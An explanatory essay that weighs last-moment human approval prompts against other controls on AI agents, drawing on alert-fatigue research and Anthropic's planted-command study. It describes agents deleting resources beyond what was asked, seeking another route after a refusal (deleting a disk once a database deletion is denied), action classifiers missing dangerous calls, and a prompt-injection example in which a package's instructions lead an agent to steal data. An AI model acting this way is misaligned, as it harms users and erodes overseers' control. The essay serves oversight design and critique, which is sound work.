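# Why last-moment human approval is a weak control point for autonomous agents

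## What last-moment approval is, and what other controls an agent can have

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by calling software tools. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or delete servers, and it picks most of these steps itself. Some steps can do damage, so many agents pause before a risky one and ask a person to say yes or no. Last-moment approval is this decision on a single proposed action just before it runs, and the message that asks for it is an approval prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found last-moment approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, which is a single action that an agent takes on the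 outside world.

Several research groups, and at least one company that sells agents, now doubt that human oversight should rely on approval prompts. They argue, roughly, that people click through too many prompts, know too little about each one, and still take the blame when something breaks. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which other controls could have stopped the same action.

### From a request to a tool call

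Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. The language model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as "delete database" and the database's name. Other software carries out the call, and the approval prompt appears after the model writes the call but before the software runs it.

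LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes the approval sequence in *Human-in-the-loop*. After the model generates a response, and before anything runs, the software checks each tool call in the response against a policy that the developer has written. Some tools run without approval. If a call needs approval, the software saves the agent's state and halts. A person can then approve the call, edit its values or reject it with feedback. Approved and edited calls run. After a rejection, the model receives a message in place of the tool's result, and the loop continues.

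The person approves or rejects one tool call at a time, and only the calls that the policy holds for approval. If the developer forgot to list a dangerous tool in the policy, no prompt appears when the agent calls it.

### An invented case: the idle database

Suppose a small company's cloud bill has grown, and an engineer tells an agent to clean up the cloud project, the account through which the company rents its servers, storage and databases. The agent lists everything in the project and checks the last two weeks of activity. It deletes some old disk images and test servers, asking the engineer to approve each deletion, and then comes to a database called "orders-test-2". No program has connected to it in those two weeks, so the agent proposes to delete it. But the company's invoicing program reads that database on the first of every month. The database was set up for a trial and kept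 its name when the company began using it permanently.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic separates overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges how far an action's effects reach. The database example is an honest mistake, since there is no attacker and the command looks ordinary.

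A control point is a place in the life of an action where someone or something can prevent, stop or limit the harm. The database passes seven of them:

1. Design. The agent's builder could leave out the deletion tool, or supply one that switches a database off and erases it only after thirty days. The engineer would then have nothing irreversible to approve.
2. Permissions. The company could give the agent credentials that work only on resources with a "temporary" label. This is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its present task needs, and the deletion would fail whatever the agent or the engineer believed.
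3. The plan. The agent could first show what it means to remove and on what grounds. An engineer who reads "databases with no connections in fourteen days" might think of the monthly jobs. Or might not.
4. Monitoring during the run. A colleague could watch the agent and stop it, or an action classifier, a model that judges each proposed tool call, could block the deletion because a request to "clean up" never mentioned a database.
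5. The approval prompt. The engineer sees a delete command with the name "orders-test-2", after a dozen harmless prompts, and answers.
6. Detection afterwards. On the first of the month the invoicing program fails and sets off an alert, and the log of tool calls shows why.
7. Recovery. The company restores the database from a backup, provided it has one and the agent didn't clean that up as well.

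This order is a little idealised. In Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier, fixed rules apply first, and the classifier judges the remaining actions at the moment when a prompt would otherwise appear. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user directly for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Hardly anyone proposes the prompt as the only control. Wang and colleagues found limits on an agent's reach, such as permitted folders, in 16 of the 21 products they examined and written policies in 14, and the Model Context Protocol also calls for access controls, rate limits and logs. The disagreement is over which of these controls to rely on most.

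### Other kinds of human involvement

People often say "human in the loop" when they mean the approval prompt, and the phrase covers several other things a person might do.

A person can approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, shows the user the whole intended course of action and lets them edit it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that plan review catches more danger, since people may well reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. Approving a plan is also a weaker check than it looks, because an engineer who accepts "remove idle databases" has agreed to a rule without knowing that the rule will apply to a particular database.

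Interrupting a running agent is another kind of control, in which the person has to notice something and step in without being asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, though much of the interrupting isn't about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

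Another control is review of finished work, which comes too late to save the database but can find faults that no single approval prompt would show. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report on a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck the answer fell within tolerance, and the team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

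All of these controls are forms of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Companies sometimes present approval as nearly all of that oversight. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users that they were always in control because ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Passi and Singh also suggest that confirmation prompts are popular because adding one is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

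### What "weak" means

Calling a control weak means little unless one specifies what it is weak at. Four tests seem to cover most of what critics and defenders care about.

A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it stops. Both matter, since an approver who says yes to everything never raises a false alarm but misses every danger. Wang and colleagues credit last-moment approval with a strong security guarantee because each sensitive action has to wait for consent. Approval does guarantee that wait, but the miss rate depends on the person deciding whether to consent.

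Passi and Singh argue that a person can't intervene well without first knowing what the system can and can't do and seeing enough of what it is doing. Approval prompts often don't provide this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, counts 31 in which the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Better prompts could fix only some of this, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For instance, rewording the delete command would not tell the engineer about the invoices.

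While designing the agent, the builder can still choose almost any control. At the approval prompt, the person can approve, edit or refuse the action, and once a database has been deleted, they can only repair the damage. Even a refusal may not stop the agent from trying something similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. For example, an agent refused permission to delete a database might propose deleting the disk that stores it.

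Last-moment approval can interrupt a person many times during a single task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to restructure a login module and gets dozens of prompts. A permission rule needs attention when someone writes it and then works unattended. Controls set up in advance still take work, though. Anthropic describes sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what running code can reach, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

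### The argument, premise by premise

With those tests in hand, the case against relying on the prompt runs as follows:

1. Approvers stop attending to prompts as the prompts repeat.
2. Even an attentive approver often lacks the context needed to judge the action.
3. Approval moves blame onto the approver without giving them matching control.
4. Other control points prevent or limit more harm for the same effort.
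5. Therefore designers and organisations should not rely on last-moment approval as their main safeguard.

Any of the four premises can be false while the others remain true. The first assumes many prompts, but an agent could ask rarely. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public API appear irreversible, so an agent that paused only for those would stop about four times in 500 calls. This is a rough guide, because a model classified the calls and the rate surely varies from job to job. With so few prompts, our engineer would be fresh when asked about the database but would still know nothing about the invoices, so the second premise would still hold.

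An approval prompt can include information that helps the approver judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that vendors show whether the action is recoverable, and a prompt could also list which programs had used the database over the past year. An engineer who ran the invoicing that relied on the database would need neither. But neither the added information nor the engineer's own knowledge helps much if this is the approver's sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

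Unlike the other premises, the third is mainly a complaint about fairness. Passi and Singh warn that users become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb blame for a system over which they had little control. This could be true even of an approval prompt that caught every mistake, and an organisation could avoid it by giving its approvers time, training and real authority. The premise may still bear on safety indirectly, since a company that can blame whoever clicked yes has less reason to fix its permissions.

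The fourth matters most, because if approval misses a great deal and everything else misses more, approval is still the thing to rely on. There is some evidence that other controls do miss more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of each action with rules that people wrote beforehand, and the rules blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task required. But of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, only 15 ran automatically. Users approved the other 133 at prompts, which appeared because their own rules had told the agent to ask. Most of the failures under the rules were therefore also failures of approval. The study still gives reason to doubt that making a decision earlier improves it, but it tells us little about what happens when a builder removes the deletion tool altogether.

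The conclusion is about how much to rely on the approval prompt, and its critics mostly don't want to abolish it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign oversight around what people can attend to. Wang and colleagues call human participation indispensable because a user's request rarely contains enough information for a model to work out what the user would permit. They found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, but that finding is out of date, since Claude Code has done so by default for most of its subscription plans since August 2026. When Anthropic announced that change, it still advised people to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high and the agent is changing live systems. The company in the example could narrow the agent's credentials, delay every deletion by thirty days and keep asking the engineer about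 databases. If the engineer then approved a deletion by mistake, the company would have a month to notice that the invoices had stopped.

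## How repeated alerts wear down attention

The engineer in the database example had answered a dozen harmless prompts before the one that mattered. People in other fields have long asked whether this kind of repetition makes mistakes more likely. Doctors get warnings about drug interactions, nurses hear heart alarms all day, and almost anyone with a browser has clicked past a security notice. Researchers call the problem alert fatigue, a decline in response to warnings as they become more numerous and repetitive.

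A doctor who overrides a drug alert lets the prescription go ahead, just as an engineer who clicks yes on an approval prompt lets a deletion go ahead. But hospital software shows the alert because something about the prescription looks wrong, whereas an agent usually asks for approval because of the kind of action it proposes, whether or not anything looks wrong. A larger share of approval prompts therefore probably concerns harmless actions, so if anything they wear down attention more than drug alerts do.

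### Four explanations for a missed warning

"Alert fatigue" describes what people do and leaves open why they do it. At least four mechanisms could produce it, and they call for different remedies:

- Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. The engineer has clicked yes on the same box so often that they no longer read it. A box that looks different might help, at least for a while.
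- Overload means too many prompts on top of difficult work, with no time to pick out the ones that matter. Fewer prompts per task would help, and so would an easier task.
- Learned distrust comes from false alarms. After forty prompts about nothing, the engineer quite reasonably expects the next one to be about nothing. Only prompts that are right more often will change that.
- Rare targets are easy to miss even for someone who is trying to find them. The engineer reads each command but gives up looking early, because nearly every command is fine. Cutting the number of prompts helps here only if the share of dangerous ones goes up.

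Several of these can operate at once, and few studies separate them cleanly.

### Drug alerts and heart alarms

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish overload from habituation. They studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million clinical reminders (that a flu vaccine was due, for instance) and 326,000 drug alerts. The share of reminders they accepted was about 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. These are relative differences, so an acceptance rate of 20% would drop to about 14% with one more reminder per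 visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

To test for habituation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were getting used to a reminder, acceptance should have started high and then dropped. That happened with only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, and the more likely reason is that patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

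Six reminders is not many, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year, so they may have become used to reminders long before the new ones appeared. A randomised study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, did find that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The overload result is also limited because it compares different clinicians with different patients. Contrary to that result, clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this.

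Their data reveal little about how volume affects responses to drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those alerts and the rate could hardly fall further. Other hospitals have recorded less extreme figures. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of alert. The rates don't seem to have improved since. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

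In the exception from the 2006 review, doctors at a teaching hospital in Birmingham overrode 85% of the most serious interaction alerts but only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts. They could not have told the two apart if they had stopped reading alerts altogether. They seem to have learned which alerts were worth reading, which looks more like distrust of particular alerts than a general loss of attention.

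Intensive care staff would have good reason to distrust their alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm for 461 patients in five units of a San Francisco hospital. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded traces and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of those alarms, so the overall rate is less typical than it looks. However, the false share was also 87% for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that set off alarms in 183 patients. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of the 168 real tachycardia alarms lasted the thirty seconds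 that would call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do describe a death reported in the news in 2010. The patient's falling heart rate set off several alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. A broader review of wearable monitors, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting. In some of these studies, staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

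Some of this noise is avoidable. One patient in San Francisco averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because the patient's heart rate hovered around the default limit of 130 and the nurse had not raised the limit. But removing irrelevant alerts may change behaviour only modestly. Ancker and colleagues cite a study at a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reviews newer proposals, such as grading alerts by severity, asking doctors for a reason before they override a serious one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on each doctor's past responses. So far, the evidence that these are feasible comes from single hospitals. Suppressing alerts based on past responses also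 seems risky, because the software would hide alerts that a doctor had dismissed out of habit, leaving the doctor no chance to reconsider them.

### When clicking through is the right answer

Van der Sijs and colleagues stress that a doctor who overrides an alert may be correct, and argue that only unjustified overrides are a problem. In two of the studies they reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of the alerts were false. A doctor can also have good reason to override a valid alert, for example when the patient has no good alternative to the drug or the doctor plans to watch for the side effect. In one of those studies, expert reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' overrides of valid alerts. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that when a patient had already been taking the drug, the odds that the clinician would accept an interaction alert were about 97% lower, as one would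 expect if the clinician knew the patient had tolerated it.

Other reviewers have approved of fewer overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), they judged 68.2% of 496 overrides in primary care appropriate. In a New York hospital that van der Sijs and colleagues discuss, doctors overrode 68% of all warnings about doses for patients with kidney disease and 48% of the valid ones, so they distinguished valid warnings from invalid ones to some degree, but not very well.

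The objection does show that a high override rate can't prove inattention. Nor can a high approval rate, and a little arithmetic makes clear how uninformative the number is. Let *p* be the share of prompts that concern a dangerous action, *m* the approver's miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

approval rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

If 1% of prompts are dangerous, an approver who used to catch all of them and now misses them all raises the approval rate by only one percentage point. Suppose two engineers each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. One reads carefully, refuses nine of the dangerous actions and wrongly refuses ten harmless ones. The other reads nothing and refuses nineteen at random. Both approve 98.1% of the prompts, but the first lets through one dangerous action while the second lets through nearly all ten on average. The low rejection rate that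 Anthropic reports for permission requests in Claude Code could come from either kind of engineer.

To find out whether people are paying attention, a researcher needs prompts with known right answers. Experts can label a sample afterwards, without seeing what the approver decided, or the researcher can plant dangerous actions among the real ones. Either method gives separate miss and false-alarm rates. To show that repetition is the cause, the researcher would also have to compare the same person early and late in a run of prompts, while keeping the share of dangerous ones constant. Ancker and colleagues could do none of this with the more than one million alerts they studied, and they say that fewer overrides might not mean fewer wrong overrides. Experiments on people supervising AI agents have begun to use prompts with known answers.

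Asking people whether they feel tired of alerts is a poor way to measure alert fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a hospital worker said they felt no fatigue because the alerts were useless and nobody relied on them.

### Consent boxes, app permissions and browser warnings

Computer users have been accepting dialogs for decades. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the button labels presented the choice as voluntary, and more likely to consent when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. Using response time and use of the online help as signs of whether people were thinking or reacting, the researchers concluded that people had become habituated to such dialogs.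 They guessed that the habit came from licence agreements in other software. If so, the builder of an agent that requests approval only twice a day still can't count on fresh attention, because users will bring habits from other programs.

People can also overlook alerts for reasons unrelated to repetition. In 2012, Android phones showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app, such as the right to read contacts or send text messages. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 choose and install apps. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 20 people in the laboratory who did not look, only three said they used to look and had stopped. One woman had once worried about apps that requested her location, but became habituated as app after app asked for it. Ten of the 20, however, did not know the list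 existed, so habituation does not explain why they overlooked it.

Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered three questions about permissions correctly, so many people would have misjudged the list even if they had read it carefully. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

The best evidence against a blanket pessimism comes from browsers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Firefox and Chrome to follow what people did at more than 25 million security warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore such warnings. In the field, most people heeded most kinds:

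| Warning | Firefox: users who clicked through | Chrome: users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The last row shows two browsers warning about the same problem, with very different results. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman, used the word "untrusted" and took three clicks to bypass, while Chrome's took one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered, because 84% of the people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Part of the gap arose because Firefox remembered exceptions and Chrome did not. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and continued to another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also made it impossible to bypass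 warnings on some important sites, which removed the cases where people were most likely to turn back. The Firefox figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to users of a pre-release version.

However, design was at least part of the cause. When Google later released a redesigned identity warning with visual cues that steered people towards the safe choice, the share of Chrome users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

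The accuracy of warnings probably matters as much as how often people see them. The list of malicious sites behind the malware and password warnings had almost no false entries, while an identity warning often meant only that somebody had configured a server badly. People clicked through 23% of the malware warnings and 70% of the identity warnings. Exposure alone can't explain that difference, because during the month of the study, the Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings showed about 2.8 each, and those that showed any identity warnings showed about 3.7.

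Users also showed signs of fatigue. The most common identity error made up 56% of Chrome's identity warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates were much less common, and users clicked through them 57% of the time and took longer to decide. So the first premise of the case against approval prompts holds, but more narrowly than its advocates sometimes claim. Attention does fall as warnings multiply, but how far depends heavily on whether the warnings are usually right and how they are presented.

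### When danger is rare

Unlike an accurate warning system, an approval prompt that appears for every deletion mostly interrupts people without good reason, and its approver has to find the occasional bad action among many good ones. Psychologists have studied that task as visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in cluttered images somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

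In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment but let half the participants press a key to take back their previous answer. Twenty young adults searched pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds for a tool. Those who couldn't take back an answer missed 10% of tools when half the pictures had one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. Those who could missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of the misses were therefore keypress errors. People had got into a rhythm of answering "no tool" and noticed the tool just after pressing the key. For an approver, the equivalent would be a short delay before an approved action runs, with a button to cancel it.

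Twenty volunteers are a small sample, but *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists replications of the basic effect with baggage images, driving hazards and mammograms. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for forbidden items by players of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Radiology may be a partial exception. Fleck and Mitroff point to a study in which rarity had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists found disease. They suggest this is because a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while a baggage screener spends three to five. An engineer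 with dozens of prompts to get through surely works at a pace closer to the screener's.

When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they say a target is there. Cox (2026) describes this as the usual interpretation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. These habits save time and reduce false alarms. They don't require boredom or fatigue, so a rested and conscientious approver could fall into them too.

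If the effect carries over to approval prompts, a company that makes its agent safer but leaves every prompt in place makes each remaining danger easier to miss, because a smaller share of the prompts are dangerous. Fewer prompts would help if the company removed mainly the harmless ones. The analogy has limits, because anyone who looks long enough can see a hammer, but looking longer at "orders-test-2" would not reveal the invoices.

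Airports have a partial remedy in software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the fake. The planted images make targets less rare and let the airport measure a miss rate, which it could never do with real bombs. Laboratory evidence for the benefit is fairly good but comes with conditions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, and it also produced more false alarms.

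Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread planted targets through a search task and gave feedback after each one, and people missed fewer targets. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind had been planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked more readily at things resembling the planted target, without inspecting more of the display or lowering their standard of evidence. By the same logic, an approver tested mostly with planted deletions might get better at spotting deletions but no better at noticing that an agent was about to email a customer list to the wrong address.

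## How often people catch a dangerous agent action

In 2026 Anthropic tested people who approve agents' commands by planting a dangerous action and recording who noticed, roughly as airports test baggage screeners. It published the results in August, in the article announcing that Claude Code would use auto mode by default, leaving most approvals to an action classifier.

### One planted command per tester

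Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

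The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
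| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Alert fatigue would produce a drop like this, but the two rates come from different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of that command at random. If people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the drop reflects differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

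The article doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, so the 5% is hard to interpret. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

### What a routine prompt adds to a classifier

A system could use both checks and run a command only if the classifier and the person both allow it. The testers caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both checks would therefore have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions to block those six additional commands.

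Two checks work best together when they fail on different things, but the commands that got past the classifier tended to get past the testers too, presumably because they looked less alarming. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught fewer, and chance alone would not readily explain the gap.

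Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If most of the classifier's misses involved the same one or two, the 5% measures how people responded to those commands and is weak evidence about second checks in general.

Stopping six dangerous commands is still worthwhile if one of them would have erased a production database, but the extra prompts may make the reviewer less attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with every request, and compares a guard that sends the reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the model, safety peaks when the guard sends only some of the actions. Beyond that point, the loss of attention outweighs the additional mistakes caught. The study had no human participants, so it shows only that an extra prompt could make things worse.

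It also matters whether the person can overrule the classifier. If both must approve an action, a careless approver only wastes time. If the person can approve an action that the classifier has blocked, a careless approval removes the protection. People as inattentive as the testers would have let through 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier stopped. The real number would probably be much lower, because prompts that appear only after a block are rare and give the person a reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's experiment didn't test prompts of that kind, so its results are evidence only against routine prompts, which appear whether or not anything looks wrong.

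### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to the product. It also wrote the classifier's list of things to block and presumably helped decide which commands counted as clearly dangerous, so the test may have favored the classifier by using the same idea of danger.

These results may understate how well people catch dangerous actions at work. The testers were in a borrowed environment with none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to read the prompt than an engineer whose home directory is about to be deleted. Some may have noticed the danger and clicked yes anyway because they correctly guessed that nothing bad would happen. It's also unclear how much programming they did for a living, since the article calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption.

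Other features of the study could make participants look better. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were easy to spot, whereas our engineer's "orders-test-2" looks harmless. Everyone also met a dangerous command within a single session, which is probably far more often than in ordinary use. The true figure for working engineers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but only an enormous bias could close a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for commands as blatant as the planted ones.

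The gap is probably narrower for subtler actions, because the classifier does worse on them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had stopped some of them. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company conceded at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

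In April, outside researchers also stress-tested the auto mode classifier (Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites evidence that automated permission systems miss some escalations when the request is deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the spring, so older results may not hold for the current version. They are still a reason not to assume that the 89% figure applies to ambiguous requests such as "clean up the cloud project".

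The programmer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after Anthropic's August announcement. He believed the human result, and wrote that asking people to click OK every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. But he had doubts about the classifier meant to replace human approval, which blocks 89% but still lets through 11%. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he couldn't see any version of auto mode stopping. In his example, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the tool that fetches them steals data. A person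 would probably approve that command too. Willison concluded that he should find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### People do better when they expect trouble

No independent group seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but a few have measured something close to it, with very different results.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some commands are routine, and others would destroy files or expose passwords. Players missed about one threat in three on average, but only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands.

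That last figure suggests that the testers in Anthropic's study mostly knew enough to recognise a bad command. Wauters's players knew that threats were coming, about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, and an average game lasted only about ten decisions, so they had no time to get bored. Many of them probably found the game through Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, so they may also have known more to begin with.

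Even with these advantages, some players succeeded only by blocking too many safe commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt, although the goal of the game was to spot the bad ones.

In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The group denied 59.6% of those seven, missing about 40%, and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

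Some of these approvals barely count as misses. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group refused 68% of the overreach. But 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

These results fit the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. People stopped roughly 60% to 70% of the actions that deserved refusal when these made up a third or more of the total, compared with 14% when a session contained only one such command. But the studies also differ in who took part, how long they worked and how plainly the prompts described each action, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity. For example, the prompts in the simulated day used plain language and gave the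 amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, which is more helpful than seeing a shell command.

People also do badly when nothing warns them to expect an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work through realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV could bias the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% felt confident about spotting risks from AI. Technical experts were often more susceptible, which Li and colleagues attribute to experts trusting the agent's process over the content it produced. Participants were judging an agent's work rather than answering approval prompts, so the 8.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different things.

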